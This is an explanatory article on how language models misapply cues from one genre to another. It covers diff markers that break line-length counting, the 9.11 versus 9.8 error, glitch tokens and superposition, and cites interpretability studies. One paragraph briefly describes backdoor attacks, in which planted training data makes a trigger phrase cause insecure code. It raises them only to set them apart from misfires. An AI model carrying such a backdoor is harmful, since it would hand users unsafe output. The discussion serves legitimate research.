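# When language models apply the habits of one kind of text to another

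## What a genre cue is and why a language model acts on it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of writing that includes news, computer code, mathematics, scripture, error logs and chat. The network learns the conventions of each kind of text and the signs that distinguish one kind from another. Sometimes one of those signs appears in a different kind of text, and the model continues with the wrong conventions.

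A commenter on *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, a post on the forum LessWrong about oddities in OpenAI's early model GPT-2, gave a small example, apparently from that model. The commenter typed the start of a programming loop, with a row of solid black blocks where the name of a list would normally go. Sometimes the model didn't continue the code. One continuation was a line of dialogue, "I'm not a scientist!", from a speaker whose name began with "Dr". Another was the word "[REDACTED]" over and over. Black blocks are common in the SCP stories, a large body of online horror fiction written as censored laboratory files, and both continuations read like fragments of these stories.

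A *genre* is a kind of text with its own conventions, such as program code, verse, chat or SCP stories. A *cue* is a surface feature, such as a string, word, format or sentence pattern, that is common in one genre and rare in others. A model's *learned prior* for a cue is what its training data has led it to predict when that cue appears. A *misfire* is processing that suits the cue's usual genre but is wrong for the text at hand, which belongs to another genre.

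### Why prediction pays for guessing the genre

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of one. The model receives each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary with a method that Tang, Qi and colleagues explain in *GlitchPatch* (2026). It starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs, using rules learned from a body of text.

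*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. In base 2 the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this a huge number of times. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into an assistant, largely through example conversations and ratings of its answers.

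Most training text has no label for its genre, yet a sermon, a software manual and a film review continue quite differently after the words "In the beginning". A model that spreads its probability over all the possible continuations has a higher training loss at every token than one that favours the right genre. Even a slight sign of genre can therefore improve the model's predictions, and the earlier it appears in the text, the more predictions it can improve.

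Coin tosses provide a simple example. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) on strings of ones and zeros from two kinds of coin, one giving a 1 on 20% of tosses and the other on 80%. They trained a second transformer on coins of every possible bias. On new tosses from the two kinds of coin, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the best possible predictors for the two cases is 2.290 bits. The first model had learned from training that there were only two kinds of coin, and this improved its predictions by almost exactly as much as it would for the best possible predictor.

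Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to language in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They built 32 artificial grammars from five levels of rules, with two alternatives at each level, and trained a transformer on unlabelled strings from all of them. Given only the first five tokens of a new string, this model finished it grammatically 81% of the time. A second model, which serves as a useful control, was trained with full labels naming the rules in force in front of half its strings. Without labels, it finished none of the five-token openings correctly, and it needed about 25 tokens to match the first model. The second model was much worse at inferring the grammar from a short opening, and it had less to gain from learning to do so where a label already supplied the grammar.

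Developers have also used such labels on purpose. *CTRL* (2019) put a "control code" in front of every training text so that users could later ask for a genre by name. According to *BOLD* (2021), some of the codes stood for Wikipedia and for particular Reddit discussion boards. Later work put web addresses in the same position. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that scrambled addresses helped as much as real ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from grouping documents together and has little to do with what an address means. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference, but the earlier study had found topic labels about as good as addresses, so it is not settled whether topic labels help. If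 the result for format holds up, a plausible reason is that a model works out a text's format so quickly that a label adds nothing.

Inside the network, each token has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents it and that each layer revises. Hidden states contain information about genre. *Higuchi* provides evidence of this, as does *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025), which compared several language models and found that their hidden states cluster by the subject area of the question. A *feature* is a direction in the hidden states that stands for some recognisable property of the text, such as being in French. A network can hold more features than a hidden state has numbers by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. An *attention head* is a component that brings information from selected earlier tokens to the current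 one. At a closing bracket, for example, a head might fetch information from the matching opening bracket.

### The model as a Bayesian reader

There is a standard way to write down what an ideal predictor would do with a mixture of genres:

p(next | text) = Σ_g p(next | text, g) · p(g | text)

Here g runs over the genres. For each genre, the predictor multiplies the probability that a given token would come next if the text belonged to that genre by the probability that the text does belong to it. It adds up these products to get its forecast for that token. The probability of each genre starts at how common the genre is. Following Bayes' rule, each token in the text then shifts probability towards the genres in which that token is more likely.

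The formula comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which uses "concept" instead of "genre" and an integral instead of a sum. The paper is about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Xie and colleagues proposed that the model infers from the examples which kind of document it is continuing, such as a biography that moves from name to nationality. They proved that in an idealised setting, the weight of every wrong concept relative to the right one shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than is lost at the awkward joins between examples.

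They also trained small models on artificial documents from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. A model trained on a single concept did not improve with more examples, and models also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training mixture.

Xie and colleagues make two assumptions in their proof that matter for misfires. The first is that the model fits its training data exactly. The second is that no delimiter, meaning a token that separates one example from the next, is much more likely under one concept than under another. They explain that a badly chosen delimiter could distract from the examples. A genre cue is much more likely under one concept than under others, so the main theorem does not cover it. The theory still gives a way to calculate how a stray cue should affect an ideal reader.

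A git diff lists the changes between two versions of a file, in the format of the version-tracking program git. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that diffs make up 5% of all passages and prose the other 95%, and that a certain marker occurs in 60% of diff passages and 0.01% of prose passages. Before any evidence, the odds are 19 to 1 against a diff. The marker is 6,000 times more likely in a diff than in prose, so when it appears the odds become 6,000 to 19, or about 316 to 1, in favour of a diff. With no other evidence, the probability of a diff is then 99.7%.

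If the cue is surrounded by ordinary words, each twice as likely in prose as in a diff, and each word is treated as independent evidence, then every word halves the odds that the text is a diff. The probability of a diff is still 55% after eight words, but it falls to 38% after the ninth. After twenty words, the odds have fallen by a factor of 2^20, a little over a million, and the probability is about 0.03%.

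An ideal reader would therefore almost ignore the marker in clear prose. A model that still treats the passage as a diff has made an error the formula does not predict. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) put the diff marker "@@" in plain prose, and a model lost count of the characters in the line. The explanation had to come from how the network computes, not from the formula.

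A network could end up like this because of how attention works. An attention head selects earlier tokens by a numerical match, and one distinctive token can produce a strong match whatever surrounds it. In the invented example, a head that responds to the marker regardless of genre is right in 99.7% of the passages where the marker occurs, and it is wrong in only about one in 10,500 passages overall. Those errors add very little to the loss, so training is unlikely to replace this simple rule with one that accounts for genre.

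But the calculation allows only two genres, which is a weakness. Programmers also keep manuals and notes under git, and a diff of a manual is full of prose words. If a tenth of all diffs were of that kind, the twenty words would do nothing to rule them out, and the odds would be about 32 to 1 in favour of a diff. Other evidence would have to settle the matter, such as the absence of the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines in a diff. It is worth checking whether an overlooked genre would make the model's response reasonable before blaming a misfire on the network's internals.

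Words in running text are not independent, so twenty of them provide less evidence of genre than adding up the evidence from each word would suggest. But a page of prose has several hundred words.

By this standard, the black blocks in the loop are a weak case. The prompt contained little besides three short words of code and a long row of these censor bars, so an ideal reader might also have expected horror fiction.

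### How far real models behave this way

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the main argument against the Bayesian account in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a property that any Bayesian forecaster must have when the order of the data does not matter. After seeing fifty tosses of a biased coin, the forecaster must give the same forecast for toss 51 as for toss 60. The forecast for toss 60 must also stay the same, on average, if the forecaster first makes up tosses 51 to 59 and treats them as data, because invented tosses contain no new information about the coin.

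Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models mostly passed when they continued the fifty tosses with 25 of their own, though GPT-4 drifted even then. More of the models drifted when they generated 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test when numbers from a bell curve replaced the coin tosses. Falck and colleagues concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

The objection seems right for exact Bayesian inference, but it is weaker against the looser claim that a model weighs genres roughly as the formula describes. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step builds up over a long run. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 63%. They deliberately kept their tasks small and artificial, and they suspect that post-training made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less Bayesian than the older GPT-3. A model that assigns some probability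 to the data not being coin tosses might also drift while still following Bayes' rule.

A more awkward problem is that for ordinary text nobody knows the right answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large practical models, again as inference over hidden concepts. But *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents, notes that for a pretrained model it is often unclear what the single Bayesian target should be. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that without the true probabilities one cannot tell Bayesian computation from learned rules of thumb. This limits the formula as an explanation, because if a researcher may choose the list of genres after seeing what a model did, almost any behaviour will fit.

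Artificial data avoids the problem because its ideal forecast can be computed. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes training in which every sequence comes from a newly sampled artificial language, so the model can lower its loss only by inferring the language from the tokens so far. Feder and Urbanke mixed three families of sources without labeling them for the model, and found that after four tokens their four-layer transformers were within about 0.005 bits of the best possible forecast.

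In another test directly relevant to misfires, they trained a transformer on sequences in which each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols, with the two symbols following separate patterns. Then they shuffled the tokens' meanings. An ideal predictor restricted to the training family keeps splitting each token into the old pairs, and in the harder version of the test its loss was still 2.299 bits per token after 1,024 tokens. The transformer's loss was 2.309. More text did not correct either of them, because the right interpretation was not among their options. So even an ideal predictor can keep misfiring on text that belongs to none of the genres in its training. It should not misread plain prose, though, because any language model has been trained on a great deal of it.

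Feder and Urbanke caution that a close match in loss does not show that the network carries out the Bayesian calculation internally. Their largest model also has only 26 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial system. They expect the match to break down when training data are not fresh draws from a stable class of sources, as may well be true of internet text. The formula is best used as a yardstick for how much weight a cue deserves. If a model gives the cue much more weight than that, the excess needs another explanation.

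### What counts as a misfire

Plenty of model errors involve an odd string in an odd place, so it helps to be strict. A case has to meet three conditions:

1. The cue is informative in its home genre.
2. It appears in the other text for a different reason.
3. The processing it sets off is right at home and wrong there.

These conditions draw on a distinction in Eisenstein's *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). If restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a favourable review, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in a given review does not alter whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal. The word is informative, but the right answer does not depend on it. A program that relies on the word will do well on these reviews and badly on reviews from a town with other tastes. Regularities that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general are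 called *spurious correlations*. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described relying on them as shortcut learning.

The one difference between a genre cue and "pizza" is that the right processing often does depend on the cue in its own genre. In a diff, for example, the marker shows where a new block of changes begins. The cue becomes irrelevant only in the other kind of text. This suggests testing a model by adding the cue to a text whose correct reading it should not alter, or removing it from one, and seeing whether the output changes. Somebody still has to judge what the correct reading is. Eisenstein argues that statistics alone cannot supply this judgement, because in realistic language nearly every word correlates with nearly every label to some extent.

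The conditions exclude planted backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds examples to the training data so that a chosen trigger phrase makes the model misbehave, perhaps by writing insecure code. The trigger works much like a cue, and the network may well handle the two in similar ways. But the model learned the association because an attacker wanted the bad behaviour, and that behaviour was not the right response in any home genre. A misfire can arise without an attacker, from data that nobody has tampered with and that the model has learned well.

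They also exclude *glitch tokens*, which are vocabulary entries that make a model's output inconsistent with its input. Early examples were strings such as "UCHIJ", which GPT-2's tokenizer treats as a single token. *Glitch token catalog almost a full clear* searched a recreation of GPT-2's training data and found "UCHIJ" in 5 of 20,610 files, always as part of a longer string in crash logs from the game Minecraft. "EngineDebug", from a game's error log, was in 3 files, and "EStreamFrame" was in none. Such strings were probably common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the text used to train the model. The model then has almost no experience of how the token is used, so the failure comes from a missing prior, whereas a misfire comes from a strong prior applied in the wrong place.

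Rarity does not explain every glitch token. A full stop followed by an opening square bracket was also on the list, even though it occurs in 20,604 of those files. The author guesses that the deciding factor is how much a token helps to predict the tokens after it.

Glitch tokens still occur. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, by asking the model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. The model failed at least one of these tests on 17% of the tokens. This is a broad definition of a glitch token, since a model may know a word well and still miscount its letters. A clearer example is "fortawesome". A model given this single token described a game about building forts, but it described the intended icon library when given "fort awesome" with a space.

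Tang and colleagues' repair fits the diagnosis of a missing prior. They replaced each glitch token, where they could, with a sequence of ordinary tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens across ten models.

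## A git-diff marker that makes a model miscount the length of a line

Court rulings, old emails, scanned articles and much source code have lines of limited width, so a new line starts when the next word does not fit. To predict such text well, a language model must predict where the lines end. But its input is a sequence of token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has or how far along the line it is.

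Gurnee and colleagues worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this. They then used that explanation to construct an input that would make the model fail.

### How the model finds the end of a line

One test passage, wrapped at 50 characters, ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word.

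The model starts counting in the first layer, where some attention heads use the previous newline as a reference point. For the first few tokens of a line, such a head attends to the newline, meaning it draws information from there. Further along, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. Its attention roughly indicates how many tokens have passed since the newline, and a token averages about four characters.

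For example, a head might stay on the newline for four tokens and then cover a window of eight. While it attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 16 characters, or four tokens of about four characters each. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the current token must be at least twelve tokens into the line, and the output favours about 48. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Other heads switch at other points, and their outputs add up. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

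The model stores the count as a position along a twisting curve rather than as one growing number. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, which fits almost entirely into six dimensions. Ten features cover it, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses this curve. When they removed the dimensions that contain it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. When they replaced the stored count with the average for another count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

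The model computes the line width in a similar way. Each newline token holds a count of the characters since the previous newline, which is the width of the line that just ended. A partly separate set of attention heads computes this count by attending from each newline to the one before it.

*Boundary heads* then compare the two counts. An attention head scores an earlier token by multiplying two vectors, a query from the current token and a key from the earlier one:

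score(i, w) = q(i) · k(w)

Here i is the count so far and w is the width stored at the newline. The head's weights rotate one curve against the other so that the score is highest when w is slightly larger than i. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is almost full, whatever its width. This would not work if i and w were represented as plain numbers, because their product grows as either one grows and has no peak where they are close. A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. The same method works when double newlines or vertical bars separate the lines.

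Late in the network, the model combines its estimate of the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. Some features activate only if the word is too long for the space and raise the probability of a newline, while others activate if the word just fits and lower that probability. The model represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from the words that don't.

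### The marker in ordinary prose

Gurnee and colleagues next examined the important counting heads on a wider range of text and found cases in which heads that normally attend from a newline to the previous newline attended to "@@" instead. These cases came from git diffs, where each block of changes opens with a header such as "@@ -14,30 +31,24 @@", which gives the block's position and length in the old and new versions of the file. After the second marker, git often copies a line of code from the file to show where the block belongs. Attending to the marker makes sense here because the code begins after it, and a count from the newline would include about twenty characters of header.

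The researchers then put "@@" into the passage about aluminum without changing the line lengths. As they expected, the heads now attended to the marker as well as to the newline. The insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original passage.

To check whether any odd pair of characters in the middle of a sentence would disrupt the prediction, the researchers repeated the test with 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Half of the strings were a repeated character, but this repetition made no clear difference. Most strings had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and nearly all of these looked like code or delimiters. Besides "@@", they included two vertical bars, two closing braces, two greater-than signs and a doubled backtick. Strings that drew more of the heads'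 attention away tended to disrupt the prediction more.

This does not yet prove that the model miscounted. "@@" is evidence that a text is a diff, and lines of code are not filled to a fixed width like the lines of a wrapped email. A model that took "@@" as a sign that the passage might be code could reasonably predict fewer line breaks, even if its count was perfect.

Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, where programmers' habits should not matter. Adding "@@" to one of them still changed the answer, regardless of the order of the answer options. When the text after the marker was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as the shorter one. This is the study's best evidence for a misplaced starting point, because it is what we would expect if the model measured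 the text from the marker onwards.

It is less clear whether the model miscounts the current line or the line width in the wrapped passage. If it counts the current line from the marker, the count is too low and "aluminum" seems to fit. If it measures an earlier line from the marker, the width is too low, and the boundary heads detect no match because the current line is already longer than that. Either error would lower the probability of a newline. The second seems more likely because the heads that attend from newline to newline measure width, but both may occur.

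Gurnee and colleagues call the misapplication of a learned prior, such as the role of "@@" in diffs, "one possible interpretation" of their results. Their caution is reasonable, since they tested one model and put all 180 strings into one passage. They also did not report whether starting the count at "@@" improves the model's predictions in real diffs. The diff format makes it plausible that this is the right processing there, but that is still an assumption, and the case counts as a misfire only if the assumption holds.

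### What an attention pattern shows about cause

The insertion test shows experimentally that the marker changes the output, but not that it does so through the distracted heads. The evidence for that step is a correlation across strings, supported by the fact that the researchers predicted the effect from what they knew about the heads.

An attention head's output is a weighted average of what it reads from each earlier token:

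output = Σ_p a_p · v_p

The weights a_p add up to one, and v_p is the information that the head would take from token p. An attention pattern shows only the weights. If a new token takes a share a of the attention, every other token's share shrinks by the factor 1 − a. In an invented example, if "@@" takes 40%, a newline that had 90% drops to 54%. The head then receives less information from the newline and some from the marker, but the pattern doesn't show what the marker's information is or whether later layers use it.

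In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining attention heads and give examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku in which where a head attends is misleading. One head attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. This looks meaningless, but an earlier head had stored information about Zambia at that word, and the later head was apparently responding to a mention of a different country, Ivory Coast. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Similarly, a head that attends to "@@" may be reading something earlier layers stored there, such as a count or a sign that a diff has begun.

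They also found that one of the line-width heads from the line-breaking study has three unrelated jobs. It links newlines, it links the pieces of long words, and it links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". These jobs covered most of the behavior they observed, and "@@" was not among them. Diffs may be too rare to show up in such a survey, or the marker may affect other heads more. The examples were incomplete even for years. Luger and colleagues had to try one year after another to find that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 and not for later years.

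Gurnee and colleagues don't report a direct test of this route, which would leave the marker in the text and stop these heads from attending to it. If the model then predicted the newline again, the heads would be responsible for the failure; otherwise, the change in their attention would be a side effect or only part of the cause.

### Counting in other models

Claude is not the only model with this counting mechanism. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in models whose weights are public. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the line breaks.

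| Model family | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | 12–20% |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 36% |
| Pythia, 410 million parameters | 64% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters and up | 61–68% |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than a Pythia model with fewer parameters. T-Tech concluded that the skill depends more on the formats in the training data than on model size. If so, counting is itself a habit that models pick up from certain kinds of text.

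In the better models, a simple linear readout could recover the character count from the hidden states, and the average states again lay along a helix-like curve. This evidence is correlational, and part of the curve's shape may come from the test, since it makes about one turn in 155 characters, close to the line length that T-Tech chose.

Causal evidence came from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain most of the curve made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The researchers also trained a small add-on solely to bring the model's internal counts closer to an ideal helix, with no feedback on the model's output. This reduced the average error in placing a line break from 13.5 characters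 to 7.3. Ordinary training on the line breaks themselves reduced it to 4.6.

However, copying the tidied helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The training must have improved something else as well, so the helix is only part of the mechanism in Llama.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a related mechanism in a larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters. They asked it for sentences of a set length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer tracked how much of the sentence was left, comparing position with target length in the same geometric way as the boundary heads in Claude. The heads were also active near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets quoted in news articles. The articles don't state the length limit for tweets, so the model has to recognise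 a tweet before it can apply the usual maximum it has learned for that genre, which in this case gives the right result.

In one experiment that bears directly on the marker, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length between backticks, followed by the start of a third. They then replaced the hidden states at the two closing backticks with states from a prompt whose strings were shorter, and the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. This intervention showed that the model keeps information about length at closing delimiters.

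This gives some support to the learned-prior interpretation of the 180 strings. A doubled backtick and a doubled vertical bar were both among the few strings that strongly disrupted the newline prediction in Claude. Much like "@@" in a diff, each can mark a place where a new count should begin, since the relevant length starts at a backtick for text between backticks and at a vertical bar for a table cell. The match is only suggestive, though, because it involves two different models.

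None of these three groups inserted "@@" or a similar string to see whether the model would miscount. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the illusion in another model. The experiment would not be difficult, because several open models now predict line breaks well enough for a failure to be visible.

### Whether this is ordinary distraction

Delimiters other than line breaks also affect language models. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between example questions in a prompt, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 29 for Gemma-2-9B and 46 for GPT-4o.

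They also had the model look up an entry in a small dictionary. Their score for attention to the right entry was 25% higher when newlines separated the entries than when spaces did. Telling the model which character was the separator usually helped. On one test of common sense, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 30% to 58%. Su and colleagues did not trace these effects to particular genres, but their results fit the idea that models associate a delimiter with the kind of content it separates.

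Any irrelevant text may distract a model, and "@@" may be just one example. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model raises the probability of any word that has already appeared in its input. Even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before an unrelated question, becomes more likely as the answer. The probability of such a word was tiny, but it could grow by a factor of 10 to 100. Niu and colleagues linked the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads, and switching those heads off greatly reduced it. They looked for these heads in only one model, as *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

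This kind of copying would make "@@" more likely to appear again in the output, but would not by itself make a line seem shorter.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, asked why irrelevant text also weakens the right answer. In one of their examples, putting the sentence "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the model's score for "Berlin". In five open models, they found attention heads that copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the position where the model answers, but the copied material had almost no direct effect on the score for "Berlin". The score fell mainly because certain heads, which they call intrusion heads, moved part of their attention to the irrelevant sentence and so contributed less from the question itself. The difference in support for the right answer shrank considerably in a comparison with neutral filler text,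 so a good part of the loss seems to come from the presence of any extra text.

The twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores included none of the copying heads that Niu's method identifies. Blocking about ten intrusion heads from attending to the irrelevant text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks, which included mathematical word problems and questions about medical abstracts. The line-breaking study lacks this kind of intervention.

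Kukreja and colleagues also found a case where the attention pattern would have been misleading. In the middle layers, blocking all heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the answer position barely helped, but restoring the outputs those heads produce without that text recovered between 41% and 90% of the lost score. The irrelevant text had evidently changed the heads' inputs by other routes.

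These findings only partly support a general account of distraction. In both studies, a head divides its attention between a useful source and a useless one, and the useful source contributes less. But almost any text can distract the intrusion heads, whereas only a handful of the 180 strings strongly disrupted the line break, although all of them were two characters long and stood in the same places. General distraction may explain the moderate effect of the typical string, but the much larger effect of "@@" and the other delimiters needs a further cause. The best candidate so far is their usual role as starting points. Kukreja and colleagues did not test code or adversarial inputs and say their results do not establish robustness there, so their work does not show whether the same heads would respond to a diff marker in prose.

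## Decimal numbers processed as Bible verses and dates

In 2024 several chatbots became notorious for answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. The decimal 9.8 is bigger, because it equals 9.80. But people also put a dot, colon or slash between two numbers when they write Bible verses, dates and software versions, and in those uses 9.11 usually comes after 9.8. In a book of the Bible, 9:11 comes after 9:8. September 11 follows September 8, and in countries that put the day first, 9 November follows 9 August. Version 3.11 of the programming language Python came out three years after version 3.8.

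Verses, dates and versions follow the same ordering rule. If the first numbers are equal, the second numbers are compared as whole numbers, so 11 comes after 8. Decimals are compared one digit at a time from the left after the point, so .8 is larger than .11 because 8 is larger than 1.

The two rules often agree. In every pair compared here, the decimals share a whole number, but one has a single digit from 1 to 9 after the decimal point and the other has two digits from 10 to 99. The verse rule always picks the longer number, which is correct for 441 of the 801 unequal pairs, or 55%. A model that treated every decimal as a verse would score about as well on these pairs as one that guessed.

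### What Transluce found

Transluce, a research lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, investigated the error in Llama 3.1 8B and published the result in October 2024 with Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons are involved in a model's answer. A *neuron* is a unit in one layer of the network. It computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state at a token and changes the hidden state in proportion to that number.

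When Llama got the comparison wrong, neurons described as responding to Bible verses and to the attacks of September 11 contributed to the wrong answer. When Transluce silenced the verse neurons, accuracy on decimal comparisons rose by 21 percentage points. The evidence on the attention heads distracted by "@@" does not include a direct intervention like this.

The obvious interpretation is that the model orders "9.11" like a verse or a date because it looks like one. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the lab's announcement on LessWrong, described a similar case. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no rs, and the interface showed active neurons for currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model counted two. This is weak evidence, since it is one question with no comparison, but the suspected cue is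 again a string that has another meaning in other kinds of text.

### How a decimal could activate a verse feature

Features for Bible verses and dates could become active on "9.11" in two ways. One is through the learned prior, since the string is some evidence of scripture or a date and the network may represent that possibility. The other is through superposition, the overlap between the directions of different features. When one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up some of it, which is called *interference*.

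Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose, with invented labels, that three neighbouring corners stand for these features:

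| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Date | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Bible verse | (1, 0) |
| Decimal number | (0.31, 0.95) |

The network reads a feature by multiplying the hidden state by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If only the decimal feature is active, at strength 1, the hidden state is (0.31, 0.95) and the verse readout is 0.31. A neuron with a threshold of 0.4 would filter this out. But if the text also activates the date feature at strength 1, the two directions add up to (0.62, 0). The verse readout is now 0.62, which passes the threshold, while the decimal and date readouts are both only 0.19, so the network would detect a weak Bible verse and miss the two features that are active.

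Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. Most features are also inactive at any given token, so they seldom interfere. Filtering can also work very well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout loses at least half of the variation in each.

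Evidence from real language models is mixed. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the angles between a model's representations of separate concepts, such as the capital of Spain and the Spanish language. When the angle was small, the model was more likely to fail on questions that combined the two concepts. The angles predicted errors in recalling facts across languages and in answering multi-step questions. This is a correlation, and concepts separated by small angles may be hard to combine for some other reason.

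By contrast, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found signs that models clean up small amounts of interference. The test uses an exponent that describes how a model's sensitivity to a disturbance depends on the disturbance's direction. The exponent must exceed 2 for a model to treat more feature directions specially than it has dimensions. The measured value was about 2.3, probably an underestimate because the directions tested only approximated the model's own features.

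*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap helps it reconstruct them. If verses, dates and decimals share a direction, their similar format may be the reason.

Transluce's researchers raised superposition, in which unrelated concepts share neurons, as a possible cause. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content. If accidental overlap were the whole explanation, the resemblance between "9.11" and a verse reference would play no part in the error, so the model would not be applying a habit from one kind of text to another.

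The topics suggest that the resemblance matters. Accidental overlap should activate features on arbitrary subjects, but a 9 and an 11 appear side by side in both scripture and writing about September 11. This is only moderate evidence, though, because people notice sensible-looking groups of neurons more easily than senseless ones. A better test would be to write the numbers as "nine point eight" and "nine point one one". The decimal feature should still be active, so interference from it should persist, but a prior attached to the written form should have much less effect.

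### Whether the verse neurons respond to verses

This all assumes that the neuron descriptions are correct. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, too many to label by hand, so Choi and colleagues automated the work. For each neuron, they searched a large collection of chats and web pages for the passages that activated it most. A language model read 10 to 20 of these passages and proposed a description, and repeated this 25 times. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation on new passages, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

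On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert. These fell to 0.38 and 0.34 with a simulator not specially trained for the task. So the method is about as good as an expert, but neither is very accurate.

The choice of passages is a more serious problem here, because the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron most strongly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour a user wants to explain sometimes depends on weaker activations. A neuron may respond most strongly to "John 9:11" and more weakly to any pair of numbers with punctuation between them. Describing it as a "Bible verses" neuron would then be misleading about what it does in a decimal comparison, even though the label fits the top passages.

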